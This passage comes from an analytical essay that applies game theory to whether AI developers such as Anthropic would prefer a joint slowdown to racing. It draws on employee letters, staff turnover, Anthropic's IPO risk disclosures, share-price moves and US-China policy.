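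An earlier letter shows a clearer split between staff and management. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models without limits Anthropic had insisted on, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to refuse too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* lists the two uses they objected to, domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The staff accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that another would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They were describing a stag hunt, in which shared information is enough to hold the group together. If their executives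 wanted the contract more than a united refusal, the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma and the information would not have helped. The dispute was about military use, though, and the same people may rank the outcomes differently when the question is how fast to train.

Around the end of November, a headline on the Bulgarian news site Actualno said that people who build AI wanted companies to stop releasing their newest models, which were becoming "too dangerous". That goes further than the July letter, but a company could stop releasing models and still use them to build better ones.

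### Who leaves and who never joins

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, he wrote on X that the companies were rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk is above 10%, publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. A researcher with Hubinger's fears might stay because he thinks he can make the company's models safer, so we can't infer how dangerous someone thinks AI is from whether he leaves.

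Departures change the balance of opinion among the staff who remain. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers would vote to stop if rivals stopped. Each year a quarter of those 40 resign, compared with 5% of the others, and the company doesn't replace anyone. After three years about 17 of the 40 and 51 of the 60 are left, so support for stopping has fallen from 40% to 25% although nobody has changed their mind. People who would never work on frontier models don't join in the first place. A survey of current staff would therefore find more enthusiasm for racing than a survey of everyone qualified to do the work.

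Recruitment can have the opposite effect at a company known for caution. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. thezvi worries that candidates may cite such practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If the stated reasons are mostly genuine, cautious researchers will gather at Anthropic, leaving fewer at its rivals. Anthropic may then become more willing to start a pause, while its rivals become less likely to match it.

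Companies can also lose the cautious staff they hire. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives hired idealistic people to build safeguards, lost interest and gradually cut the team's funding. When some of those people spoke out, the company dissolved the team and announced that its work was now everyone's responsibility. A large safety team is therefore evidence of what executives wanted when they built it, but they may have changed their minds since.

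### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is better evidence than an interview, because misleading investors carries legal risk. But a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a danger than for including a remote one, so a long list of risks doesn't show that executives expect any of them. Risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An expert on share offerings told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that sprawling lists are common.

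In the filing, Anthropic told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft that called a continuous, overlapping series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". This evidence supports P > S, at least for the monetary part of the payoff.

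Anthropic also gave investors a selfish reason to want all developers to be careful. It wrote that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. It warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An investor who cares only about profit can therefore prefer R to P.

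Fixed costs, however, make joint restraint less attractive. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can use the computers to serve customers or do safety research while it delays a training run, so a short delay wastes much less than this. If a long joint slowdown reduced sales, the bills would stay the same and R could fall below P. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which suggests it could afford a few months of restraint more easily than a few years.

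thezvi draws a stronger conclusion from the filing. In his reading, Anthropic told investors that it won't pace the frontier on its own, that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei has asked for a speed limit on the same process. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down and means to race until they do, which fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. thezvi also thinks that the filing understates both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety, so the company may have softened its views for investors as it might sharpen them for the public.

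Opus 5.5 launched ten days after Amodei's September essay. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic explained that the call for a slower pace was mostly about future models that could fully automate AI research. This suggests that a company could be in a prisoner's dilemma over today's models and a stag hunt over those future ones, because racing alone becomes less attractive as the danger grows. But a company could also keep treating the next generation as the dangerous one.

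Investors can change the game without voting, by raising a developer's valuation. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise. The blog doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a different reason, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a bigger prize makes a given risk easier to accept. In the earlier two-developer model, racing alone was better than mutual restraint at risks below 10%. If the prize doubles and the catastrophe is just as bad, that threshold rises to about 17%, so a developer that puts the risk at 15% would move from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

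Anthropic nevertheless raised the idea of a joint slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Its leaders thought either that investors would tolerate the idea or, as critics of "doom marketing" would say, that it would impress investors.

Shareholders who own several AI companies rank the outcomes differently again. A fund might hold equal stakes in two companies whose boards both have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given above. Its average payoff would be 3 if both restrain, (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 if one races alone, and 2 if both race, so it would prefer mutual restraint. Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 already own Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, and Anthropic joins the index on 21 December. But these funds could do little at Anthropic except complain, because its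 public shareholders don't have voting control and index funds can't freely sell.

### One day on the stock market

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay about the training delay, and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise might mean that investors think restraint costs little or is even profitable, but it doesn't establish this.

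But the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on the same day. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, and they tend to buy near the close. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure showing the shares up only 8%, at $99, earlier on 30 November, so around half of the gain came later in the day. Index buying would produce that timing, though investors may instead have needed time to read a long essay. MSCI had also announced the change in advance, and traders who bought early would have moved part of its effect to the days before.

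The delay was not entirely new either, since Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude had sped up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, as Mynavi News reports. Investors who sold those companies and bought Anthropic were probably betting on Claude's abilities.

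The shares often moved sharply that fortnight anyway. According to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), they touched $73.85 on 25 November. By the last close before the essay, they had risen 24% from that low, to $91.88. They rose another 8.3% on 3 December, when Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100.

Minute-by-minute prices from just after the essay appeared, or a comparison with other companies that MSCI added at the same close, would show the essay's effect on the share price more clearly, but neither would show how investors feel about extinction. As thezvi remarks, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds perform identically. An investor choosing between them can ignore that outcome, so the share price leaves out a part of the payoff that may determine which game the developers are playing.

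AI shares fell sharply in September after Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Dagens PS. It is hard to tell whether this means investors prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, and a slowdown that saves a developer money takes revenue away from the companies that sell it chips.

### Washington and Beijing

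Governments could make restraint easier by requiring it, but Trump rejected the idea in September. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The next day Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

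Trump's words could come from a government in deadlock or from one in chicken that wants its rival to yield. China's agreement to talk is just as ambiguous, because two countries that both intend to race still benefit from warning each other about accidents, as the superpowers did when they kept a hotline while building missiles. An offer to limit training runs and admit inspectors would be much better evidence that either government prefers mutual restraint (R) to a race (P).

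Like a company, the American government isn't a single player. Democrats won Congress in the midterm elections, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) lists tighter regulation among investors' concerns. A developer deciding in December whether to slow down has to guess which part of the government will set the rules.

### Is China the real reason to race?

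Amodei wants American companies to slow down together but insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. These two wishes can belong to one consistent set of preferences. Suppose that two American developers are in a stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1) as long as Chinese developers stay behind. If a Chinese developer overtakes them during a joint American slowdown, R falls to 1.5. The other payoffs don't change, because in those outcomes at least one American company is still racing. The value of mutual restraint then depends on how likely China is to overtake:

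| Chance that China overtakes during a joint slowdown | R | Game between the American developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 90% | 1.75 | Deadlock |

The game changes at 40% and again at 80%. A developer with these payoffs would welcome a short domestic slowdown when the American lead is long and oppose any slowdown when the lead has nearly gone. Amodei estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months at most, so such a developer would accept a slowdown of weeks but not one of years.

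A developer that only wants to win could also cite China as its reason, so that reason needs testing. The best existing evidence that Anthropic is sincere is a rule that loses it money. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that Anthropic had stopped serving companies with majority owners from restricted regions such as China, wherever the companies are based, and that no other frontier developer had done so. The rule may also make it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Claude, but a company that used China only as an excuse would have little reason to turn those customers away.

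Anthropic's support for export controls is weaker evidence. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made limits on chip sales to China more important. Anthropic has since written that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Export controls would lengthen the American lead, leaving more room for a joint slowdown, which fits the sincere version of the argument. They also hold back Anthropic's competitors at almost no expense to Anthropic.

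An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. If that is right, R should fall much less than the table assumes when China overtakes. But the objection is about whether Amodei should fear a Chinese lead, and he could be wrong about that and still be sincere.

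A better test is whether a developer's position changes when the lead over China does. If new export controls or a failed Chinese training run added six months to the lead, a sincere developer should accept a longer domestic slowdown, while one using China as an excuse would carry on as before. Another test is to offer a verified agreement that covers Chinese developers. A sincere developer would then drop its objection rather than look for a new one. Which rules a developer opposes by citing China also matters, because the argument makes sense against a long halt in training but much less against a duty to report accidents, which barely slows anyone.

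According to Dagens PS, Reuters described Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's answer to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI was the competitor that mattered that month. One launch can't settle the question, since a company may compete with OpenAI for customers and with China for the long-term lead. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check the records of the meetings where executives choose training and release dates. If the records show that executives constantly discuss OpenAI and Google but bring up Chinese developers only when preparing testimony for Congress, China is probably not the reason the company is racing.
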